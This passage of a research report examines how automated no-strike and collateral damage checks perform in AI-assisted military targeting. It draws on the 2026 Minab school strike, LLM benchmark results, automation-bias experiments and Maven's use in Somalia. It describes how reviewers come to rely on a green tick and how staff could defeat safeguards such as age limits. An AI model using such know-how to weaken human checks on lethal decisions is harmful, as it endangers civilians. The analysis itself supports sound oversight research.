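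*WARBENCH* tested contradictions more directly by replacing 40 percent of the tactical information with conflicting reports. The quality of Claude Opus 4.6's decisions fell from 0.84 to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.74 when the same share of the text was removed. Models tended to pick one report and ignore the conflict, which would be dangerous if the NSL and an aid group's email gave different addresses for a clinic. The test is extreme, and people might also do badly with so much false information. The score also covers matters such as timing and the safety of friendly troops, so it does not show how many more civilians would be at risk.

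### Writing the rules out instead

Some researchers avoid language models and write the knowledge out as explicit categories and rules. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Collateral Damage Assessment Model for AI System Target Engagement in Military Operations*, do this for attacks on an enemy's AI systems, including cyberattacks. Their model has four parts:

model = (C, A, R, I)

C is the set of categories, such as "target AI system" or "effect". A contains their attributes, such as a system's accuracy. R contains the relationships between things, such as which attack produces which effect. I contains the particular cases. The model describes an effect by its duration, spread, type of damage, severity and likelihood.

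Rules then turn these facts into conclusions. One rule calls for measures to reduce collateral damage if its probability is at least 0.75 and its severity is "severe". A reviewer can see exactly which values triggered the rule, and the same values always give the same result, so the reasoning is much easier to check than a language model's. A drawback of the fixed threshold is that the rule does nothing at a probability of 0.74. Somebody also still has to estimate that probability.

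Maathuis and Cools demonstrated the model on one invented case, a malware attack on an enemy command system that shares computing infrastructure with civilian hospitals. The model's categories could describe such an attack, but they did not compare its predictions with real outcomes, so the demonstration does not establish their accuracy. The model could identify the risk to the hospitals only if someone had recorded the connection. For bombs and missiles, the approach would need new categories and data, though a language model could help fill them in from documents while the rules stayed fixed.

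### Recognising a red cross

Military tests may also leave out signs that a person or place is protected. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* argues that developers train targeting systems mainly to detect threats, and that the Pentagon does not specifically require the systems to recognise aid workers. Protected emblems such as the red cross, and the logos of aid groups, seem to be missing from the training data or to be treated as background noise. This is partly an inference, because the military's training data is not public.

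Software could mistake aid workers for a military unit. To stay safe, they travel in convoys, sometimes in armoured vehicles, store supplies in guarded compounds, use a lot of communications equipment and talk regularly to armed groups. A system that has learned only what threats look like could flag them for these precautions.

A Just Security article proposes pass/fail tests in which a system must not recommend a strike when a protected emblem is present. Before using a system in a new region, the commander would also have to confirm that testers had checked it against local aid groups and civilian conditions. The article argues that the duty to protect civilians remains even though an enemy could misuse the emblems or tamper with the training data.

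The proposal is practical because testers can put emblems into images and count how many the system misses. It would help most with marked convoys and hospitals, but would do little for an unmarked school or for an agent that reads only text.

### Testing people and software together

A model's good score alone would not show how safe the check is. Shoker and Dorsey argue that testers should examine the whole system: the model, its data and screens, the people who use it, the chain of command and the speed of work. A model that does well in a controlled test may do worse with old data, and a reviewer with only twenty seconds may miss mistakes they would catch in ten minutes.

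The Pentagon reported that an AI assistant called AskSage cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 percent during an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey note that nobody has independently verified this figure, and that saving time is not the same as improving accuracy. A useful test would also count the errors staff made with and without the assistant.

Testing everything together is slow, and the result applies only to the arrangement tested. A new model, a different database or a faster pace could change the outcome. Tests of single skills are still useful for rejecting weak models early and for finding which part of a system failed.

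### The number nobody has published

No public test has measured how often an agent misses protected sites in realistic target folders. *WARBENCH* reports that 27 percent of legal violations, pooled across nine very different models, involved attacks on protected sites, but this does not show what proportion of protected sites any model overlooked.

To find that proportion, testers would need folders in which they already knew every protected site, including places with old addresses, missing list entries and conflicting reports. They would then calculate:

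miss rate = protected sites the agent failed to report ÷ protected sites present

Evaluators would also have to count false alarms, because an agent could reach a miss rate of zero by flagging every building. Trained analysts would need to work through the same folders with and without the agent to show whether the agent improved on current practice.

A test of how often an agent misses protected sites would have to be large. If the agent missed none of 300 independently chosen sites, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate was below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 sites without a miss. Shoker and Dorsey report that the US credits AI-enabled systems with generating roughly 1,000 targets a day in Iran. If one target in ten had a protected site within the hazard area, a miss rate of 1 percent would mean about one overlooked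 site a day.

Outsiders cannot easily fill this gap with existing military tests. *SALUTE* (2026), which introduces another defence benchmark, reports that the developers of MilBench, a US Army test, keep it private so that models cannot learn the answers. It also reports that *WARBENCH* had no public test package. The military may have measured miss rates in secret, but outsiders cannot compare an agent with the analysts it would assist unless the results are published.

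## Why did the checks miss the school in Minab, and would an agent have caught it?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. It killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a naval base, and US target records still listed it as military. An agent that searched only those records would have made the same mistake, but one that also looked at public maps or recent images would probably have noticed the school. That might not have stopped the strike, because commanders had reportedly bypassed warnings that their intelligence was out of date.

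### The strike and the death toll

The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) gives the fullest account of the morning. The strike came on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40, and when the news reached Minab, school staff phoned parents to collect their children. The provincial governor said the strike came at about 10:45. But a father interviewed for the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) said he arrived at about 11:20 and was waiting outside for his two sons when the first missile hit.

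Several weapons struck at least five buildings in the compound, and the Associated Press could not establish how many hit the school. Eight munitions experts told the Post that a video appeared to show a Tomahawk cruise missile striking a building nearby. The US Navy fires Tomahawks, and neither Israel nor Iran has any.

Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. The lowest comes from the prosecutor in Minab, and DeCamp (2026), *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, gives the breakdown: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, one teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. The monitoring group Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, and puts the total between 157 and 168. Iranian state media soon put the total at 168, but by July they were reporting 168 children and 14 adults, according to Cohen's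 CNN article *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The Airwars count is the most reliable because it is based on names, and it makes a figure of 168 children unlikely.

The Pentagon had still not published its findings on the school strike by 26 November, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek analysis. It opened a formal investigation in March after a preliminary assessment found the US at fault, Michigan Public (2026) reported. An officer from outside US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, submitted a report in April. In May the head of CENTCOM said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon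 release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth meant to withhold the report until after the November elections.

Most of what follows therefore comes from officials who spoke anonymously. Some may have reasons to shift blame between the command that ordered the strike and the agencies that supplied the intelligence. President Trump has said he does not think the US was responsible, although he later said that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces might have been the cause.

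### How the error passed each check

The school had been separate from the base for about ten years. The Post and a New York Times analysis carried by TribLive used satellite images to trace the changes. The 2018 details come from Bloomberg's investigation, as retold in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration.

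| Date | Change at the site |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Roads still connect the building to the rest of the naval base |
| 2015–2016 | New walls cut it off, and it gets its own entrances |
| 2017 | A play area is visible on Google Earth |
| 2018 | Images show painted walls and a football pitch |
| 2019 | A US analyst records the changes |
| 2022 | More walls separate a medical clinic from the surrounding buildings |

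Accounts differ on what US officials thought the building was. One person told the Post that officials had identified it as a factory and approved it as a target. Another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. The Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder described a naval facility. Either CENTCOM's intelligence staff or the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) was probably responsible for updating the building's record in the target database, and a person familiar with the process told the Post that the volume of targets could have overwhelmed the staff. According to a New York Times report cited by Human Rights Watch (2026), CENTCOM officers created the strike coordinates from outdated DIA data.

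An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in an intelligence tool that had no link to the target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the official record. A US official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school, but that the people developing targets did not know.

The New York Times reported that the images used for the strike were seven years old. Their age cannot be the whole explanation, because images from early 2019 would have shown the dividing walls and the play area, which had been there for about two years. Either nobody looked closely, or the reviewers did not recognise what they saw because the record had led them to expect a military building.

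No public account says whether the no-strike list (NSL) included the school. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre, told the Associated Press that the centre's staff knew the list was out of date, and that work on updating it stopped when Hegseth cut the staff.

A collateral damage estimate does not catch a misidentified target, so it would not have helped if planners were aiming at the school building itself. If they were aiming at a depot next door, the estimate should have included the school as a collateral object, but the analyst would still have had to recognise it as a school.

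**Vetting** is optional under US doctrine. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone requested formal vetting of this target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Three people who know the process told the Post that older targets may not have received updated vetting because of the campaign's speed and scale.

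In July, three sources told CNN that senior officials had received messages saying the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted" (Reed, *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*, 2026). The alerts were part of the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). Commanders approved the targets anyway. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

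If CNN's sources are right, this last failure is the most serious, because commanders had been warned that they might be relying on bad information. The earlier failures left them unaware that the building was a school.

### Conflicting accounts of AI's part

In March 2026, the main explanation was human error. In a Semafor report, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) wrote that former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed the analysts who build target lists before a war. He argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a closer look at the images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

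The Post reported that month that the Maven Smart System had suggested targets for the campaign, supplied coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. But a former senior defense official warned against assuming that Maven or generative AI had caused the strike. The US had been preparing targets in Iran for decades, and the official would have been surprised if this site had not already been on a list. Maven could have advanced a target that was already on a list, but nobody has shown that it did so with the school.

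The reports in June and July shifted attention to the unconnected databases and the bypassed warnings. Both problems could have occurred without AI and led to the same strike in an earlier war.

Bloomberg's September investigation brought AI back into the explanation, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review who said that flawed intelligence, outdated images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed. DeCamp and O'Connor repeat the finding about AI but give little detail. According to Erfan, Maven cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes, and some CENTCOM staff expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. This would matter a great deal if confirmed, but it comes second-hand from a partisan source. Erfan's headline also goes further than his article, which presents AI as one of three failures.

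Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding weaknesses in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. This suggests that Palantir saw a need for another check, though it doesn't prove that Maven was to blame.

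The accounts conflict less than they seem to in the headlines. Old data can explain how the school became a target, and overreliance on software may help explain why nobody removed it. Nobody was checking for outdated intelligence if staff believed that Maven was doing so and Palantir considered it the military's job.

CNN's report of warnings is harder to reconcile with Erfan's claim that Maven raised none. The platform in CNN's report may not have been Maven. Or the alerts may have been general warnings that the intelligence was old, while staff expected Maven to find specific contradictions in the file on Minab. A commander could dismiss hundreds of alerts at once if they read only "old data", but an alert reading "this building may be a school" would be harder to dismiss.

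Current and former members of the civilian protection programme told ProPublica that nobody can know whether a stronger team, without the staff cuts, would have prevented such deaths.

### Three automated checks

Whether an agent would have caught the mistake depends mainly on where it could look. This table compares three possible checks.

| Where the check looks | Relevant evidence | Likely result |
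|---|---|---|
| Official target database and no-strike list | A military record based on old intelligence | A warning about age, but no sign of a school |
| Other intelligence systems as well | The analyst's note from 2019 | A flag, if the agent can open the tool and connect the note to the target |
| Public maps, websites and recent images | The school's website, a business listing, dividing walls and a play area | A flag that the building may be a school |

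An agent limited to official records would have found a military building. Its search for protected places would have missed the school unless the NSL had an entry for it. The agent could have noticed that the intelligence was years old, but commanders had already received that warning. Larry Lewis, a civilian harm researcher, told Newsweek that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI that merely copies existing military tasks can make this kind of error faster. A check that found no protected site might even have made the old record look more trustworthy.

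A check of other intelligence systems could have found the 2019 note, but only with access to the analyst's tool that held it. CENTCOM's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS, and the number has grown since, but these figures don't show whether that tool was among them. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the target database, according to the Los Angeles Times.

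The agent would also have had to connect the note to the target. If the note gave the building's identification number or coordinates, ordinary code could have matched them. A language model would have been more useful if the note only described the building, for example as "the northern building at the old naval compound". But it might still have missed the connection, as models often did in the MA-Bench planning test when an answer was spread across several documents.

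The agent would have had a strong reason to stop if the analyst's note said the building was now a school, but a much weaker one if it said only that the layout had changed. The agent would also have found several later reviews that kept the military classification. If it simply counted them, it might have concluded that the analyst was wrong, even though those reviews may all have relied on the same old record.

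Checking public maps and recent images had the best chance of catching the school, because it did not depend on anyone in the US government having recorded the change. Reuters (2026) reported that the school had its own website, and Albergotti notes that Reuters also found it in Iranian business listings. The Los Angeles Times reported that some targeting experts want an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps for this reason.

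Some of the public evidence could have misled an agent. The Associated Press (2026) reported in March that maps labelled the neighbouring compound as a cultural complex of the Revolutionary Guard, and the school served many children of Guard families. More than 30 schools in Iran had the same name. An agent could have matched the website to the wrong school, or treated the Guard connection as confirmation that the site was military. It should have reported a possible school at or beside the target and left a person to determine which building it was.

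The result would also depend on which images were compared. A program that compared the seven-year-old images with new ones might have found almost no change at the school, because the walls and the play area were already there in 2019. It would mainly have detected the walls added around the clinic in 2022. To detect the school's conversion, it would have needed images from before 2015, when the building was still part of the base. Alternatively, image-recognition software could have looked for the features of a school, such as a playground, without comparing dates.

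According to Albergotti, the military already had software that could compare images in this way. Human reviewers normally check planned targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and they can send a suspicious one for computer analysis. It is unclear whether anyone did so here. But reviewers who trusted the old record would have had little reason to be suspicious, so a check that ran only at their request could easily have missed the school. An agent that ran the comparison on every target would have avoided this problem.

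This analysis benefits from hindsight, since the school's website and when its walls were built are now known. A fair test would run the same check on the whole target list and count the false alarms too.

### What would have had to happen after a flag

A flag from the third check would have helped only if someone had acted on it before the missiles were launched. An analyst would have had to confirm from a recent image that the building was a school and tell the people preparing the strike. They would then have had to remove the building from the strike list and check whether attacks on the rest of the compound would endanger the children.

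There was probably time to check the school against public maps. It was a fixed building that had looked the same for years, and the US and Israel spent thousands of hours preparing their target lists. According to the Post, planners added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the war. It is not clear whether the school was among them, but even if it was, a program could have made the comparison within minutes.

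The human work would have taken longer. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Suppose the check had flagged 100 of them, and an analyst needed half an hour for each:

100 targets × 0.5 hours = 50 hours of work

Ten analysts could have finished in five hours. If they had run out of time, commanders could have held back the unresolved targets and still started the war with at least 900. These figures are hypothetical, and a check that flagged half the list would have been far harder to manage. Still, the figures suggest that a specific flag takes less work to resolve than a general warning about old data, which could require staff to vet most of the list again.

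Commanders would also have had to accept the delay, which is the harder condition. According to CNN, they knew the intelligence needed new vetting and went ahead because they wanted targets quickly. A flag naming a school might have changed their minds, because ignoring it is much harder to justify than ignoring a warning about a date. But if the software had let them dismiss it with the other warnings, the strike could still have gone ahead. A hard stop would have kept the building off the strike list until a named person had explained why it was not a school.

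## Does automation make the checks a formality or make them more reliable?

Automation can do either. Software makes no-strike checks and collateral damage estimates (CDEs) more reliable if it has information the reviewer lacks and the reviewer keeps looking for what the software missed. The checks become a formality if reviewers stop looking, and the danger grows if commanders use the time saved to approve more strikes. Nobody has published measurements of these effects in real targeting, so the evidence comes from experiments on people working with software or robots, and from US campaigns in Iran and Somalia in which forces used Maven.

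### Why automation might make the checks more reliable

A program can compare every target with the no-strike list (NSL), including the nine-hundredth target of the night, without getting tired or skipping one.

However, a program also repeats its mistakes. If its search radius is too short, it will miss the same hospitals every time, while different analysts might notice some of them. Software doesn't get tired, but it can still be inaccurate. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early tests Maven correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, and only 30 percent of the time in snow, while human analysts averaged 84 percent. Newer versions may do much better.

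Software can also read more sources than people have time for, but if it notices more, it can give forces more to attack. During the 2019 US raid on Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi's compound in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. According to Shabibi, a survivor named Barakat said he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, the software found a real vehicle, but nobody established who was inside.

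A third advantage of automation is that software can log which data a check used and who dismissed a warning, whereas an estimate given by voice may leave little record. Investigators can use such a log only if someone keeps it and lets them see it. Airwars reports that after the strikes in Iraq that killed the student Abdul-Rahman, Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said Project Maven had helped identify the targets. But the command later said it could not tell whether AI had helped select the target in the strike that killed him.

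David Deptula, a retired general who welcomes these tools, adds that caution can also lead to deaths. Early in the Afghan war, a four-star general had to approve every bomb, and Deptula blames restrictive rules for Mullah Omar's escape. "How many people died because we didn't take them out that night?" he asked. Software that quickly showed who else was present might have let commanders strike without loosening the rules, though a faster check might have changed little if the rules themselves were the obstacle.

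### Why the checks might become a formality

A reviewer's screen could show a green tick for the no-strike check and the word "low" for the estimate even if the search covered only 100 metres or nobody had updated the local records for three years. To find out, the reviewer would have to open the map, the list and the images, and the software was supposed to save that work.

Nilza Amaral of the London think tank Chatham House fears that approval could become "a mere formality" because people rely on the machine's output, according to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). People who lean on software may also lose the skill to question it, according to Just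 Security.

However, human review can be a formality even without AI, as the reviews before the Belgrade and Minab strikes showed. A fair test of automation would compare how hurried reviewers perform with and without the software.

Still, a person can contribute something that a ticked box doesn't record. In 2010 Houston Cantwell, then an F-16 pilot, saw an Army convoy in Afghanistan come under fire from buildings in a town. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the law and the rules of engagement allowed him to bomb those buildings. A program that checked only whether the attack was allowed would have approved it. But he and his wingman held back because the bombs would also have destroyed nearby buildings, and the enemy fire was doing little damage. A gunship destroyed the firing positions 15 minutes later.

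Automation can also make it easier to loosen the checks. If a commander raises a casualty limit from 10 to 20, software can immediately start applying the new limit to every target, and fewer people who might object are needed to carry out the change. But commanders can also loosen rules without software, as Israeli leaders did in Gaza after 7 October 2023, and software can at least log the date of a change. The risk is greatest where operators can change a setting themselves and nobody reviews the log.

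The effect of automation also depends on how commanders use the time it saves. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict thinks AI could help but worries about speed. She told Air & Space Forces Magazine of reports that the Israeli military used AI to generate more targets in Gaza after it had exhausted a list compiled over years. Commanders could instead spend the saved time on closer review. Some wars may also be fast regardless of the software. Deptula would not use these tools in a war with China, but at the pace he expects in one, most targets might get an automated check or none.

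In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the law professor Crootof (2026) shares many of the critics' fears. She writes that AI can turn bad data into bad results "at unprecedented speed and scale", and that keeping a person in the loop does not solve the problem, because people defer to machines and are misled by confusing screens. She also warns of "moral offloading", in which handing a hard decision to a machine eases the operator's conscience. But she thinks good design can reduce most of these problems, and she blames the Pentagon for abandoning the practices that would have reduced them.

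Her argument fits Minab well if commanders did bypass warnings about old intelligence. It is less convincing as a reason to leave the technology out of the explanation altogether, because a process that works for 100 targets a day can fail at 1,000, and software helps make that pace possible.

### What experiments show about reviewers

The closest match to the green tick comes from medicine. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 Australian medical students to prescribe for nine invented patients each, choosing from lists that always included one medicine dangerous for that patient. The students could look up any drug in a built-in reference and had been warned that the software's alerts were occasionally wrong.

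| What the software did | Dangerous medicines the students missed |
|---|---|
| No software | 49.1% |
| Gave a correct alert | 8.3% |
| Gave no alert for the dangerous medicine, but a false one for a safe medicine | 77.8% |

Correct alerts helped the students a great deal, but they did much worse when the software missed the danger than when they had no software. Interruptions and more complicated cases made no significant difference. The false alert may have added to the errors by drawing attention to the wrong medicine, so the 77.8 percent may overstate the effect of a missing alert alone. Only 5.8 percent of the students had training in such systems, and experienced staff might do better.

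These figures also suggest how good software has to be before it helps. If it gives a correct alert for a share *c* of the dangers and behaves as in the last row for the rest, then:

share missed = 8.3% × c + 77.8% × (1 − c)

When *c* is about 41 percent, this equals the 49.1 percent that students missed on their own. Below that level, the students would have done better without the software. The calculation assumes they would trust poor software as much as good software, which the experiment did not test. A 2016 review by Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people make more such errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. Improving the software could therefore make people less likely to catch its remaining mistakes.

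Military training may reduce the problem. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 civilians of similar age and education. Participants had a few seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, sometimes wrong, from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

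In the easier rounds, where people could verify the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of all trials and civilians in 9.0 percent, including trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8 and 18 percent, as estimated with the researchers' statistical model. Cadets were better at the task, scoring 77 percent in practice rounds against the civilians' 52 percent, but the gap in switching remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

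Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, and conclude that distrust is more common than overtrust. That figure is doubtful, because the number of trials they analysed is about what one would expect if they had included every easy round with AI advice. They seem to have counted people who were already right, and had no reason to change their answer, as rejecting the advice. The experiment also tested only whether people follow bad advice. A reviewer who overlooks a school because no warning appeared makes the opposite error, which was so common among the medical students.

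People defer far more when they cannot check. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports a drone-strike simulation in which 135 people saw a rapid series of images marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember whether it showed enemies or civilians. A robot gave an opinion that, unknown to them, was random. When it disagreed, they reversed their identification 58.3 percent of the time. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72.1 percent to 53.8 percent, little better than guessing.

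Holbrook and colleagues did not intend their task to imitate real targeting, in which an analyst usually has maps and images to consult. But a reviewer who sees only a tick and has twenty seconds to decide is in much the same position as their participants.

Advice can also shift the moral judgement that proportionality requires. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 US military cadets who had spent three months working with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. Thirty changed their answer when the adviser recommended the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians. Of those 30, 28 changed it again when the adviser then recommended protecting civilians.

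The robot and the human had almost the same influence, so this bias is not specific to machines. No group was asked repeatedly without being given advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds only because they were asked again. Unlike a human adviser, a single program could give the same advice to every command that uses it.

However, professional targeteers may be more careful than most experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. All four that found no bias used experts doing work that fitted their jobs, and the studies that did find bias under those conditions found much less of it.

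Expertise is not full protection, though. *Black Box Warning*, a medical review, cites a study in which clinicians accepted automated heart readings with a wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases. Targeteers who have to review hundreds of cases a day also differ from the experts in the survey.

Real incidents can be hard to classify as too much or too little trust in automation. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Crootof says the ship's combat system labelled the airliner as a fighter and the crew deferred to it despite contrary data. Kahn and colleagues say the system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew rejected that identification. Because these accounts conflict, the case is weak evidence for either error.

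### A worked example

A simple model shows how these effects combine. All its numbers are invented. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 proposed targets are protected sites, and that a reviewer working alone catches 60 percent of them. With software added:

sites missed = protected sites × share the software misses × share of the rest the reviewer misses

| Situation | Sites missed |
|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 10 × 0.4 = 4 |
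| Software catches 70%, and the reviewer looks as hard as before | 10 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 1.2 |
| Software catches 70%, and the reviewer defers and catches only 10% of the rest | 10 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 2.7 |
| The same deferring reviewer, with ten times as many targets in the same period | 100 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 27 |
| All 10 sites are absent from the software's data, and the reviewer defers | 10 × 1 × 0.9 = 9 |

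The software reduces the number of missed sites from 4 to 2.7 even when the reviewer has almost stopped looking, so deference alone does not show that automation makes the checks worse. Deference does lose more than half of the possible improvement, since a careful reviewer using the software would have missed only 1.2. If the software caught less than about 56 percent of the sites, the deferring reviewer would miss more than a reviewer working alone.

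The estimate of 1.2 missed sites also assumes that the reviewer's errors are independent of the software's, so the reviewer is as likely to catch a site the software missed as any other. If both rely on the same old record, even a careful reviewer may catch almost none of the sites the software missed.

Missing data can cancel the benefit even when most of the list is sound. If two of the 10 sites are missing from the software's data and the software flags 70 percent of the other eight, the reviewer who defers to it misses almost four, the same as with no software.

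A faster pace can increase the total number of sites missed without increasing the rate per target. At ten times the pace, the checks still miss fewer sites per 1,000 targets than the reviewer alone, but they miss 27 in the time it used to take to miss 4. If the reviewer defers to the automated checks, the total starts to rise once the number of targets grows by about half, while with a careful reviewer the number of targets can more than triple before the total rises. If forces attack the same targets sooner and then stop, the campaign as a whole has fewer mistakes.

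Whether automation helps depends on independent data, the reviewer's effort and the tempo, and a problem with any one of these can cancel the gain. The model leaves out false alarms, which can also do harm. In the prescribing experiment, students withheld a safe medicine in 64.3 percent of cases when the software gave a false alert, compared with 7.4 percent when they had no software. False warnings in targeting could stop lawful strikes or lead reviewers to dismiss all warnings.

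### The pace of strikes in Iran

The war in Iran shows that a tenfold rise in tempo is realistic. US forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have processed before Maven, according to Just Security. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, Klare reports, an average of about 340 a day, well below the first day's figure. Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026).

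Fewer people may also be doing the work. Kahn and colleagues write that, before 2026, a US Army corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The number of people who reviewed targets in Iran is not public, but if 20 reviewers each worked 12 hours a day, they could spend almost two and a half hours on each target if there were 100 in a day, and about 14 minutes if there were 1,000.

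The strike count is also weak evidence of how long anyone spent on a target. Staff could have reviewed a building many times during the decades of preparation before it was struck on the first day, although its record also had more time to go out of date.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, defended the speed in March, saying that AI tools help leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". The White House said every target was a legitimate military target, while The New York Times and other outlets reported destroyed civilian facilities. The pace in Iran makes the tempo in the fourth row of the model plausible, though it is unknown how many strikes US forces would have carried out without Maven.

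### Maven in Somalia

Civilian harm in Somalia can be compared before and after US forces began to use AI there. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation published jointly with The Intercept, US forces introduced Maven's image recognition at an airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the investigation's figures. The last row is derived from the first two.

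| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |

Most of the increase in deaths corresponds to the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. Of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 correspond to the larger number of strikes and the other 19 to a higher toll per strike. The change in the share of harmful strikes is less certain, because it is based on about nine incidents before and at least 31 after and could be due to chance.

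Other changes could explain both increases. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The declaration removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians, according to The Intercept (2020). Lower-ranking officers gained the power to approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

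Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) reports that strikes rose dramatically after the declaration, with 34 in the rest of 2017. The increase therefore began before Maven could have caused it. The "before" period also includes those months, so it mixes strict and loose rules.

The counts are also uncertain. Several armed forces operate in Somalia, and New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that trackers using broad criteria can attribute other countries' strikes to the United States. With stricter criteria, they could miss covert American strikes. Information about which strikes used Maven is also classified.

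According to Bot Mutiny's account of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, the first models detected less than 30 percent of objects in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10 percent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because developers had trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from there.

The strike and casualty figures do not support the claim that Maven reduced harm, but they do not show that it caused the deaths either. According to the investigation, other factors contributed. A Palantir spokesperson did not dispute the counts but said Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The investigation includes no response from the Pentagon. In 2019, US Africa Command denied Amnesty's finding that five strikes had killed at least 14 civilians, and said al-Shabaab, the militant group it was fighting, had an interest in making false claims.

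A similar comparison would be harder for newer software. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of possible civilian harm in 2025. By 3 December 2026, the command had acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia that year.

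## What rules and designs would keep an automated check effective?

Past failures suggest six changes to the design of the checks. Nobody appears to have published a trial of any of them in targeting, so the evidence for them comes from how those failures happened and from experiments in other fields. Each change takes time, and staff under pressure could find a way around it. Congress is considering rules that would require some of these changes, but the Pentagon has cut most of the staff who could have helped carry them out.

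### Age limits and hard stops

An age limit on data would stop a target from moving forward when the evidence about it is too old. It addresses one of the failures at Minab, where the images were reportedly seven years old. The 2009 US rules had such a limit for collateral damage estimates (CDEs), usually 90 days. The workload depends on how many targets a command keeps on file. If it keeps 10,000 and each takes half an hour to re-examine, a 90-day limit would require about 20,000 hours of work a year, or roughly ten full-time analysts. Re-examining only the targets that forces expect to strike soon would take much less time.

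An age limit on a building's record should run from the date a camera or a person last observed the building. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times after 2019 without correcting its record, so the record might have met a limit based on the latest review. An analyst could still defeat a limit based on observation by attaching a new image without studying it.

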